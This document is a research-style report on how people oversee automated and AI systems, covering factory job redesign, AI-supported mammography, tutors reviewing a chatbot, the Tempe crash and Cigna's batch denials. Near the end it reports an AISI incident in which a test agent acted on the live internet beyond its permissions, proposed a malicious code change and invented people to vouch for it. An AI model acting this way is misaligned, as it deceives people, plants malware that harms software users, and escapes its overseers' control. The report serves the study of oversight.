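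People who oversee AI need a reason to answer surveys truthfully. Few people paid to check an AI's refund decisions will tell their employer that they spent the afternoon approving them unread. An outside researcher could compare reviewers' answers with how often they caught errors deliberately planted among the refunds, and give the employer only the totals.

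## Field trials that changed the jobs of people who run automated systems

A survey can show that reviewers are tired or worried, but to find out whether a different job would suit them better, an employer has to change the job and measure the results. Around 1990, psychologists studied factories where the operators of computer-controlled machines took on broader jobs. Their original jobs resembled watching an AI agent, because the machine did the work and the operator was needed mainly when something went wrong.

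### Operators who repair their own machines

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, compared two ways of dividing work between machine operators and specialists. Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators run and monitor the machine and leave its problems to engineers or other specialists. Under operator control, operators deal with most problems themselves. The study followed operators of assembly machines as they moved from specialist control to operator control.

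After the change, the machines stood idle for less time, especially the "high-variance" ones, whose problems are harder to predict. The operators also found the work more satisfying and felt less pressure, although they now had more responsibility.

Operator control could reduce downtime in two ways, which become clear when downtime is written as a product:

downtime = number of faults × average time lost per fault

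An operator who can restart a machine doesn't have to wait for an engineer, so each fault causes less downtime from the first day. An operator who repairs faults may also learn what causes them and start preventing them. That would reduce the number of faults, but only gradually.

In *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) studied a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take more responsibility for managing faults. This gave the researchers an unplanned experiment, in which they compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 afterwards. The line's running time improved progressively, at first through shorter stoppages and later through fault prevention as well. The invented figures below show how this could look over an eight-hour shift.

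| | Faults per shift | Minutes lost per fault | Total downtime | Share of shift running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 12 | 120 minutes | 75% |
| Soon after | 10 | 8 | 80 minutes | 83% |
| Later | 6 | 8 | 48 minutes | 90% |

In this example, an employer who stopped measuring after the first few weeks would see only half of the eventual improvement. The 127 shifts would cover about six months if the line ran one shift per working day, or two months with three.

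The new pay is an obvious alternative explanation. It might well have made operators restart stopped robots faster, but it explains the later drop in faults less easily, unless it also gave them a reason to learn. Comparing one line before and after a change also can't rule out the effects of ordinary equipment improvements.

Another analysis of downtime tested the two explanations on operators who had learned basic maintenance and fault correction. If the benefit came only from less waiting, stoppages should have become shorter but no less frequent. They became less frequent, which supports the skill explanation. This is some of the better evidence for Karasek's active-learning hypothesis because it comes from machine records rather than people's opinions of how much they learned. It also suggests that the specialists' job could change to training and advising operators.

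### Authority without feedback

Giving operators more authority does not always work. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (Leach, Jackson and Wall, 2001) describes an employer that made operators of complex technology responsible for more faults but did not get the performance it expected. The operators seemed to lack suitable feedback, so the researchers arranged for them to receive specific, prompt information about faults they could correct themselves.

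Operators then called engineers less often, and the number of call-outs kept falling over time. The machines also spent more time in use. Operators reported no change in motivation, but they shared more knowledge and thought themselves less likely to make expensive mistakes. Their well-being did not suffer. The feedback therefore probably worked by giving people useful information rather than by motivating them. Leach and colleagues reported in 2003 that prompt feedback helped people learn and solve problems beyond what extra authority alone achieved.

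The online shop could make the same mistake with its refund agent if it let the clerk change the agent's rules but never told her which refunds were wrong. She wouldn't know what to fix. A weekly count of the wrong refunds she missed would help a little. A list showing that nine of them involved parcels from one warehouse would help much more, because she could change the rule for that warehouse.

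### Evidence from 55 redesigns

The results of three factory studies could be due to luck. *How work redesign interventions affect performance* (Knight and Parker, 2019) reviewed 55 studies in which managers changed people's jobs and researchers measured performance before and after. Performance improved in 39 studies, results were mixed in 14, and performance worsened in two. The changes included giving people more varied tasks or more decisions to make, setting up self-managing teams, and letting people meet those who benefit from their work.

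The evidence is of reasonable quality for research in real workplaces. Thirty-eight studies had a comparison group, in some cases a randomised one, and most did not rely on people's ratings of their own performance. Mixed results were somewhat more common among those 38 (11 studies) than among the other 17 (three studies), so the weaker studies may make job redesign look slightly better than it is. Knight and Parker call the evidence "promising", the second of their four grades, which means that further research could change their confidence in it. Their count gives no average size for the improvement, and studies that found no effect may not have been published. An earlier review, from 1992, concluded that redesign made people more satisfied but did not improve their performance.

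Performance worsened in two of the studies. In one, employees became less productive after gaining more say over their schedules, which may be because they did not want it or because the change was too small. In the other, members of self-managing teams liked their work better than people in traditional jobs but were absent more and quit more often. They also had longer journeys to work and heavier workloads, so self-management may not have been the cause.

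Managers can prevent a redesign from happening. Knight and Parker mention a production line whose managers stayed authoritarian when they were supposed to hand over responsibility, and they list the 1990 study of assembly machines among those that met resistance from management. Token consultation doesn't seem to help. Ninety minutes of brainstorming added nothing to the effect of one redesign. In a call centre, by contrast, employees spent two days working out and applying solutions to problems with their jobs. They gained more control and feedback, which accounted for better performance ratings from their supervisors.

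Pay and information systems usually need to fit the new job. A shop that asks its clerk to investigate refunds but still pays her for every refund she clears has changed little about her job in practice. However, one study found that self-managing teams improved performance only where the organisation's reward, feedback and information systems were poor, perhaps because good systems left the teams less to fix.

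Knight and Parker also conclude that extra autonomy helps performance most when problems are hard to predict, as they were on the high-variance machines. By that reasoning, someone who reviews unfamiliar software written by an agent should gain more from wider authority than someone who reviews near-identical refunds.

*Job design, employment practices and well-being* (2017), a separate review, associates improvements in well-being with broad programmes that redesign jobs, change other employment practices and attend to workers' welfare together. Training may also help to start a redesign or strengthen its effect. The broad programmes are harder to evaluate because nobody can tell which part worked. According to Edelmann and colleagues (2026), most redesigns have concerned individual employees rather than teams, so an employer who wants several reviewers to share a queue has less evidence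 to draw on.

Most of these studies measured output, sales, absence or staff turnover. Very few measured how well people notice someone else's mistakes. In one exception, a pathology laboratory redesigned its work to reduce errors and improved patient safety, but it also changed its culture and procedures.

### Who reads which mammogram

A large trial in Sweden changed the job of radiologists who look for breast cancer in mammograms. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme, although very few of the women have cancer. The trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

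In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned each woman's images to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists knew the score from the start but first looked at the images without the marks, which gave them a chance to form their own view of where a cancer might be.

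The table shows where radiologists found cancers among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI-supported group. It leaves out 306 women whose images the system failed to score and who received standard reading.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

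The second reader therefore saw a group in which one woman in 14 had a detected cancer, compared with about one in 160 overall. Readings fell by 44.3%, from 83,231 in the standard group to 46,345. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved. At 50 readings an hour, the saving would be about 740 hours, but radiologists may have spent longer on high-scoring images.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for all 105,934 women who entered the trial. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. This percentage, which doctors call sensitivity, corresponds to a reviewer's detection rate. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. If radiologists had only become more willing to recall women for further tests, false alarms should have risen too.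 Treating each procedure as a single reviewer gives a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so the AI-supported procedure was better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI support was not much worse. The confidence interval allowed for at most 18% more interval cancers with AI, just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

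The figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Employers could meet the same problem if they measure reviewers by their detection rate, because a reviewer can raise hers by finding many small faults that would never have hurt a customer.

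### Directing attention with risk scores

Lång and colleagues planned to exploit the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. The results are consistent with those expectations, but the trial introduced the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

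The radiologists used their own judgment. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If they had simply approved the AI's verdicts, they would have recalled nearly all 490.

But concentrating cancers in one queue leaves very few in the other. Radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. Most radiologists in the trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year, so someone who read only low-risk images could go a year between cancers. The trial's radiologists avoided this because they also read high-risk images and images from the standard group. An employer who sent all the suspicious refunds to one expert and the rest to a junior clerk would give the clerk the kind of job in which people are most likely to miss things.

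Letting the AI clear the low-risk images by itself would remove about two-thirds of the remaining readings and miss six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. A radiologist looked at every image in both groups, so the trial did not test this, and its result is weak support for an employer who wants to leave low-risk actions unreviewed.

The trial also did not test whether radiologists tire of this work or lose skill over the years. It recruited women for about 20 months, but it could not compare radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, because the same 16 people read images for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have suffered and AI support would have looked better than it was. Budzyń and colleagues suspected the same problem in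 earlier colonoscopy trials. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much once studies show it to be safe. Testing for these long-term effects would require assigning radiologists, or whole hospitals, to work with or without AI for several years, and giving all of them the same unaided test at intervals.

### From machines and mammograms to AI agents

The factory operators and radiologists had different advantages over a clerk who approves refunds one at a time.

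| | How visible is a fault? | When does feedback come? | Can the person repair the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator with wider authority | The machine usually stops | Within minutes, when it runs again or doesn't | Often |
| Radiologist | Hidden in an image | After further tests if recalled, but up to two years later if missed | No |
| Clerk who approves each refund | The refund looks normal | Perhaps never | No |
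| Reviewer who can change the agent's rules | Sometimes visible in the plan | Depends on reports of outcomes | Often |

The operators rarely had to search for faults, because a stopped robot is easy to notice. The studies therefore show that people handle faults better when they have authority and feedback, but they provide little evidence on whether authority helps people notice hidden faults. The mammography trial is more relevant to noticing. Its improvement came from sending the right images to a second reader and showing that reader where to look.

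Both cases can occur in software. If an agent's code crashes, the developer is in much the same position as the machine operator, and letting her repair the agent's instructions as well as the code should save time. But the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the tests, so a developer with full authority over the agent would still have had to find them.

Once someone has found a fault, the authority to repair its cause is still very useful. For example, a single bad rule caused all the wrong refunds after Monday's storm.

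Preventing faults has a side effect that matters for reviewers, though machine operators can ignore it. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of the 20 faults in 1,000 actions, then removes the causes of half of them. With ten faults left, she would miss more than before only if she caught fewer than half. Prevention is probably still worthwhile, but her detection rate could fall while the shop's losses also fall, and a manager who looked only at the rate would draw the wrong conclusion.

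An operator's knowledge of a machine also goes out of date when the machine's behavior changes. A company can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, and the new one may make different mistakes. The reviewer's knowledge of the shop's warehouses, customers and refund rules would still be useful, but what she learned about how the old agent behaved might not be. She could need a new set of seeded errors to find out whether it still applies.

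## A three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI assistant

Faas and colleagues studied what it is like to review an AI's output week after week, which the factory studies and the mammography trial did not show. They followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months. They then changed the tutors' review software, basing the changes on a recent model of job design.

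### The SMART model

Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight published the SMART model of work design in 2024. It sorts the features of a good job into five groups: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. In *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they argue that the job characteristics model leaves out demands such as workload, and that the job demands-resources model has grown to include more than 30 resources, too many for most managers to use.

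They apply SMART to a mining company that automated its ore trains. The company kept more than 500 drivers in case the automation failed, which it rarely did.

| | What a good job offers | What the standby drivers had |
|---|---|---|
| **Stimulating** | Varied tasks, problems to solve, use of one's skills | Mostly low-skill tasks, such as polishing trains |
| **Mastery** | A clear role and feedback on performance | Doubt about which tasks they could do, and feedback mainly when something went wrong |
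| **Autonomous** | A say over when and how to work | Close supervision, even of changing light bulbs |
| **Relational** | Support from others and a chance to help people | No shortfall against the researchers' benchmark |
| **Tolerable** | Manageable demands that do not conflict | No shortfall against the researchers' benchmark |

More than half the drivers were dissatisfied, and over a third were bored at least half the time. They also felt that they were forgetting how to drive, as Bainbridge would have predicted, although no one tested their driving skills. The company has since let drivers train recruits and rotate between ports, but the article gives no results.

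The evidence for the model itself is mostly correlational. *SMART Work Design and Modern Sociotechnical Theory* (Oeij, Dhondt and Vaas, 2025) describes how Parker and Knight tested whether 16 narrower features of work fall into the five groups, and whether the groups are related to job satisfaction. Parker and Knight also surveyed 108 professionals on a business course and asked their managers to rate their performance. Most of the groups correlated with the ratings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024), but this may be because good performers get better jobs.

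Oeij and colleagues object that SMART has no rules for designing an organisation, so people who use it tend to address the consequences of a production process rather than their causes. In the online shop, for example, a more stimulating approval screen would not change the decision to have the agent do everything except approve refunds.

### Experts who graded everything again

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adapted SMART to oversight by combining it with the results of four workshops. Twelve people who had graded student work in computer science or psychology met in groups of three. They had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had given to 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

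Most tutors began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found that this took more effort than grading alone, and that they could not check everything in the time they had. Some felt frustrated or stressed, and others felt useless or bored.

One participant checked only answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but every correction took points away from a student and made the participant feel bad. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more. The first strategy can find only points the AI should not have given, while the second can find only points it wrongly withheld. If reviewers choose the strategy that feels better, a university could end up grading generously without anyone having decided to.

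The workshops may have exaggerated the frustration. Participants read in the introduction that such work "can be very tiring, frustrating, and hard", and that people do not improve the accuracy of AI systems. Reading this may have made them quicker to report feeling frustrated and useless. The workshops also did not measure how many wrong grades each participant found.

In a second session, the groups drew their ideal review software on paper. The researchers combined these ideas with SMART to produce twelve design considerations.

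| | What designers should consider | An idea from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stimulating** | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| **Mastery** | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty on each exercise |
| **Autonomous** | Choice of timing; choice of method | Tools to sort and group answers |
| **Relational** | Relationships with peers, with the people affected and with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for funny answers |
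| **Tolerable** | A manageable load; no overlap between the person's tasks and the AI's | Asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting grades by hand |

Two groups left out an accept or reject button for each test because deciding on every test drew them back into grading. This makes sense for someone who checks a sample, but it would not work for permission prompts, where the agent has to wait for an answer. The researchers also warn that giving the AI a personality, such as the dancing penguin one group drew, could make reviewers less critical of it.

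### Five conversations a week

The tutors in the field study taught a statistics course for computer science students, in which 159 students used the assistant, a chatbot, to work on weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week, note where the assistant had behaved badly and write how it should have behaved.

The tutors reviewed the assistant's work after the fact, and only part of it. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course. If each was a separate conversation and the tutors did only the minimum for 12 weeks, they read at most 480, or about a fifth.

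One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors completed four questionnaires and discussed the work in one-hour workshops after six and twelve weeks.

Repetition bothered the tutors throughout the study. They called the reviews "boring" and "like a chore", mostly because so many conversations were alike. But one tutor described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit". Another felt that the work wasn't a tutor's job, because tutors are there to help students. The tutors mentioned the reviews less and less in their weekly meetings, which could mean that they had settled into a routine or stopped caring.

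The tutors also did not know what counted as a fault. A learning assistant should give hints without revealing the answer, but nobody had told the tutors how much a hint could reveal. One said that writing corrections felt "like giving an opinion". The same tutor later noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

Seven of the eight tutors said in the first workshop that they could not tell what effect their corrections had. The corrections had not yet changed the assistant. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the corrections before students used a changed assistant, so the course applied them only once, in week 9. Until then, the tutors lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and no display could have shown them an effect.

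Tutors also felt remote from the students during reviews. They read what students had written but did not know who the students were and could not help them.

Autonomy and workload caused much less trouble. Tutors could decide when to review and what to look for, although some wanted more than a yes-or-no verdict. They found the demands manageable, though one eventually did not want to read any more long conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that how tolerable the work felt depended more on whether it seemed worthwhile than on how much there was. That may be true at five conversations a week, but it is little evidence of how a clerk with 300 refunds a day would feel.

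### Six changes in week 9

After the first workshop, the researchers designed five new features for the review software and one change to the assistant. They introduced all six in week 9.

| Change | What it did | What tutors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Helped |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for the others | Helped |
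| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their corrections | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Change in the AI | Revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' corrections | Welcome, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little effect on autonomy or workload |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to the student concerned | Little effect on the sense of connection |

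Seven tutors valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. Of the changes, it also carries the clearest risk that tutors will miss faults. If the assistant gives away an answer, the student has little reason to keep chatting, so the conversation may be short. A tutor who filters for long conversations would then miss the fault that the course most wants to catch. The course could let tutors choose three of their five conversations and draw the other two at random. It could also use the random ones to estimate how common faults are, which it cannot do from a hand-picked sample.

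Peer sharing gave tutors what one called "a sense of community". They had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private, so the feature made an existing habit official. It also led them to ask for more contact with students. Student messaging did not provide that contact, probably because the students were anonymous and could not reply. Some tutors did find messaging useful for dealing with a specific mistake directly, and one used it to write corrections meant for the AI.

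The revised instructions told the assistant to keep its explanations short and make its hints less revealing. At least one tutor noticed the difference. Others said they still could not see their corrections regularly leading to better answers, and they expected repetition to bother them less if they could. The tutor who liked the feedback inbox wanted comments more often, ideally in real time. For the next version, the researchers plan to extend the filter and peer sharing, update the inbox and the assistant more often, and drop the other two features.

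### When the questionnaires disagreed

The tutors' questionnaire answers did not always match what they said in the workshops. Some of the differences may be due to the wording of the questions, which Faas and colleagues published.

Tutors' comments and ratings conflicted most clearly on relationships. Tutors praised peer sharing, yet all but one rated the task as equally or less relational after the changes. Faas and colleagues suggest that experiencing some community made tutors more aware of what was missing. But the questionnaire measured only whether the work affected other people's lives and gave tutors a chance to get to know others. Tutors who showed odd conversations to colleagues they already knew would not necessarily rate either item higher.

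Something similar may have happened with the stimulation ratings. Tutors called reviewing boring, but their ratings showed no clear difference between reviewing and tutoring. One of the three questions about stimulation was whether the task involved problems with "no obvious correct answer". A reviewer without a standard to judge against faces such problems all day, so the missing standard could have raised the stimulation score while making the job worse.

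Tutors complained less about workload in the second workshop, but they rated the task as somewhat less tolerable. The end of term was approaching, and their own courses were taking up more time. One of the questions was also about whether some people accepted the tutor's work while others did not, which measures disagreement about standards more than workload.

Mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. If ratings were as likely to fall as to rise, all seven would rise by chance less than 1% of the time, although a change in all the tutors' circumstances could also have caused the increases. Tutors still said they did not know whether their corrections mattered. Their ratings could rise despite this because the questions covered goals and feedback on performance but not whether corrections changed the assistant.

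The workshop discussions suggest almost the reverse of the ratings. From the ratings alone, an employer would have concluded that the new software damaged relationships and largely solved the problem of mastery. With so few people, the discussions are more informative than the ratings, though tutors may have been polite about features in front of the researchers who built them.

### A missing standard and a missing link

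Faas and colleagues conclude that better software could not solve the tutors' two most persistent problems. An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them somewhere to discuss it. But someone with authority over the assistant has to decide how it should behave, or the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

Without a standard, it is also impossible to measure how well anyone reviews. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations contain a hint that gives away the next step, and a tutor flags 27 of them and nothing else. The tutor's detection rate is 90% if such hints are faults, but all 27 flags are false alarms if the hints are acceptable. Combining the tutors' views would still require someone to choose a standard, because a majority vote would produce a different assistant from a rule that one tutor's objection is enough to make a hint a fault.

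The link between a correction and its result is missing. A screen can show that a correction changed the assistant only if the organisation uses corrections to change it. The factory operators who received more authority without suitable feedback still needed that feedback. For most of the course, the tutors had no authority over the assistant and were not told of any results.

This conclusion is persuasive because it follows from how the course was set up and does not depend on the small sample. It also answers part of the objection by Oeij and colleagues, since the researchers started with the interface and traced the trouble to higher-level decisions. It is weaker as a general claim about what interfaces can achieve, because the course updated the assistant only once. The study could not show how tutors would have felt about the same software if it had reported a real change every week.

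### Would better work catch more faults?

The tutors were few, and they reviewed conversations only as a side task. The rest of their job gave them colleagues, students and more varied work, which a full-time reviewer might not have. They used the new software for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. All six changes arrived together, and there was no comparison group. The researchers sorted the tutors' comments using the SMART categories, so the results' fit with SMART does little to test the model.

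The study's most important gap is that it did not measure how well tutors detected problems. According to Gaube and colleagues, poor motivation can make people less able to notice signs of a problem, which is a reason to expect a link between satisfying work and detection. But an earlier experiment shows that good results and satisfying work do not always occur together.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) asked 274 people to rescue a simulated delivery drone from ten critical situations. Some could choose from six actions, while for others an AI narrowed the choice to four, two or one. The AI always kept the right action if there was one, so people with a single option made the best decisions. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with all six. The gap in felt autonomy grew from about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale after the first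 decision to 0.9 after the ninth.

Those people did well because the AI was perfect. If it had been wrong, they could not have corrected it, so their accuracy is no argument for giving reviewers a single button. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the experiment, emphasises that people with a choice performed better if they felt more autonomous. Each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. However, people learned whether they had saved the drone before they rated their autonomy, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. An alarm also announced every critical situation, so nobody had to detect one.

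A test of whether the tutors' changes improve detection would first need a written standard. The lecturer could then plant conversations that break it and give only half the tutors the new software. Eight tutors would be too few. If each tutor reviewed five conversations a week for 12 weeks, and one in ten was planted, each half of the group would see 24 planted faults. A difference between 60% detection in one half and 80% in the other could easily be due to chance.

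## Case reports of sign-off without review, and what the law requires

After a serious oversight failure, investigators sometimes reconstruct what the overseer saw and did, and how her employer had tried to keep her attentive. The tutors' study could not provide such an account because nobody recorded which faults the tutors missed.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the operator's work from the car's data and a camera that faced her.

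She was what Baum and Laux call a switch. The car drove itself around an 11.2-mile loop while she was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Serious failures were rare across the fleet. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, which occurred over about 18 months, another vehicle hit an Uber car.

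The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator instead of braking hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the danger without help.

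The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous loop, without incident. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her less hard.

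The operator had the authority to take control and could do so by turning the wheel. Taking over required little more than marking the event on a tablet and reporting it to a supervisor. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of knowledge about the system. The more likely explanation is that she was alone with an uneventful task and nobody checked whether she was doing it.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat beside the operator to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could watch video from the inward-facing camera but rarely did unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's video. Uber rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required measuring how well she watched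 the road.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. A severe penalty such as dismissal probably deters few people who don't expect anyone to check on them.

The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Boredom may have contributed too. In the cockpit experiments, complacency appeared when people had other assigned work, whereas this operator had little to do and found her own distraction. The two explanations suggest somewhat different remedies, but a second person in the car could help with either. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

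It also stopped disabling the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are optimistic. Even so, a safeguard that didn't depend on the operator's attention might have saved the pedestrian.

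### Claims denied in seconds

Review can also fail when a person must approve decisions before they take effect. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster.

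Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the timing is strong evidence that the doctors didn't examine the files. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a simple rule may sort most claims correctly. But a doctor who never opens a file cannot find the exceptions, and may hear about a wrong denial only if the patient appeals. Batch signing probably did more than any other part of the job to prevent review, because doctors could sign off on many claims with one action, while reading even one file would have taken minutes.

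### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve simulated hacking challenges. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it.

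The maintainer had help from a member of the public who, according to AISI, was suspicious and tested the code. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had publicly warned that the change contained malware. He had been looking for projects to work on to improve his chances of an internship. Two accounts controlled by the agent told him he was mistaken, and he said their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone."

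Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks supported his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have rejected the change without Demir's warning.

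Several features of the maintainer's role made refusal easier. The project did not need the change, so rejecting it was safe, whereas the refund clerk delays a customer's money whenever she hesitates. The maintainer could also examine the full code and refuse it without asking permission. Because the code was public, someone with no stake in accepting it could examine it too.

Demir's test mattered because it produced evidence about this particular code. The agent's invented reviewer offered only reassurance, as did the agent in the coding experiment when people asked it whether its own work was correct. Claude's opinion was less independent than the test, since the company that made Claude had also made the model behind the attack. Testing was also risky, because a reviewer who ran the code on an ordinary computer could have lost control of the computer. The agent briefly had access to Demir's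 isolated environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

An employer can copy most of these features, but it can't rely on the same luck. Nobody had assigned Demir to review the project, and students won't come across a company's private code by chance. The company would have to give a second person the time and access to review it.

AISI, the organisation in charge of the agent, also failed to oversee it adequately. The unauthorised activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI discovered it only when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. They could have stopped the agent at any time, but they had no monitoring designed to alert them when they should. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly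 enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network limits and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

The three individual roles differed in more than how carefully people worked.

| | Tempe operator | Cigna's doctors | Open-source maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | The same loop, 73 times | More than 300,000 denials in two months | One disputed change |
| Time to decide | A few seconds, without notice | 1.2 seconds on average | No fixed deadline |
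| Information | A view of the road, but no useful alarm | A batch of flagged claims | The full code and a public warning |
| If the person does nothing | The car drives on | The denial waits for a signature | The project stays as it is |
| Cost of stepping in | An event to report | Minutes spent reading each file | An argument with strangers |

### Why cases cannot give failure rates

A detailed case can show how a failure happened and rule out some explanations. The Tempe investigation shows that a camera adds little oversight if nobody watches the recordings. Without the investigation's evidence on fatigue, an employer might have concluded that shorter shifts would solve the problem.

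Investigators usually study an overseer because something has gone wrong, and they seldom know how many others behaved the same way without causing harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If operators were distracted on 5% of those runs, one distracted run in 2,500 ended in a death. If they were distracted on half of them, one in 25,000 did. The crash report is compatible with either rate. The count of 18 operators who broke the phone policy doesn't show how common distraction was, because managers mostly looked for violations after receiving a report.

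Cases of successful review have the same limitation. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs under AISI's test conditions, but that figure doesn't measure how often maintainers catch malicious code. Malicious changes become known only when someone catches them or they do visible damage, so any count leaves out those that remain hidden.

A short version of a case can also leave out part of what worked. The opening summary of AISI's report mentions only the maintainer who refused the code, while the member of the public who tested it comes up further down. An employer who read only the summary might not pay for a second reviewer.

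### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent and most coding agents would probably fall outside this category. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the Act divides the work between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

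Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly covers how the provider designs the system. The design must let overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret or override its output, and stop it. It must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and report risks.

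The 2024 text sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so employers can't count on the original timetable.

The Act did not apply to an American road test in 2018, but comparing its requirements with the Tempe operator's job shows how much those requirements leave to interpretation.

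| Requirement | What the Tempe operator had |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Training that covered its limitations |
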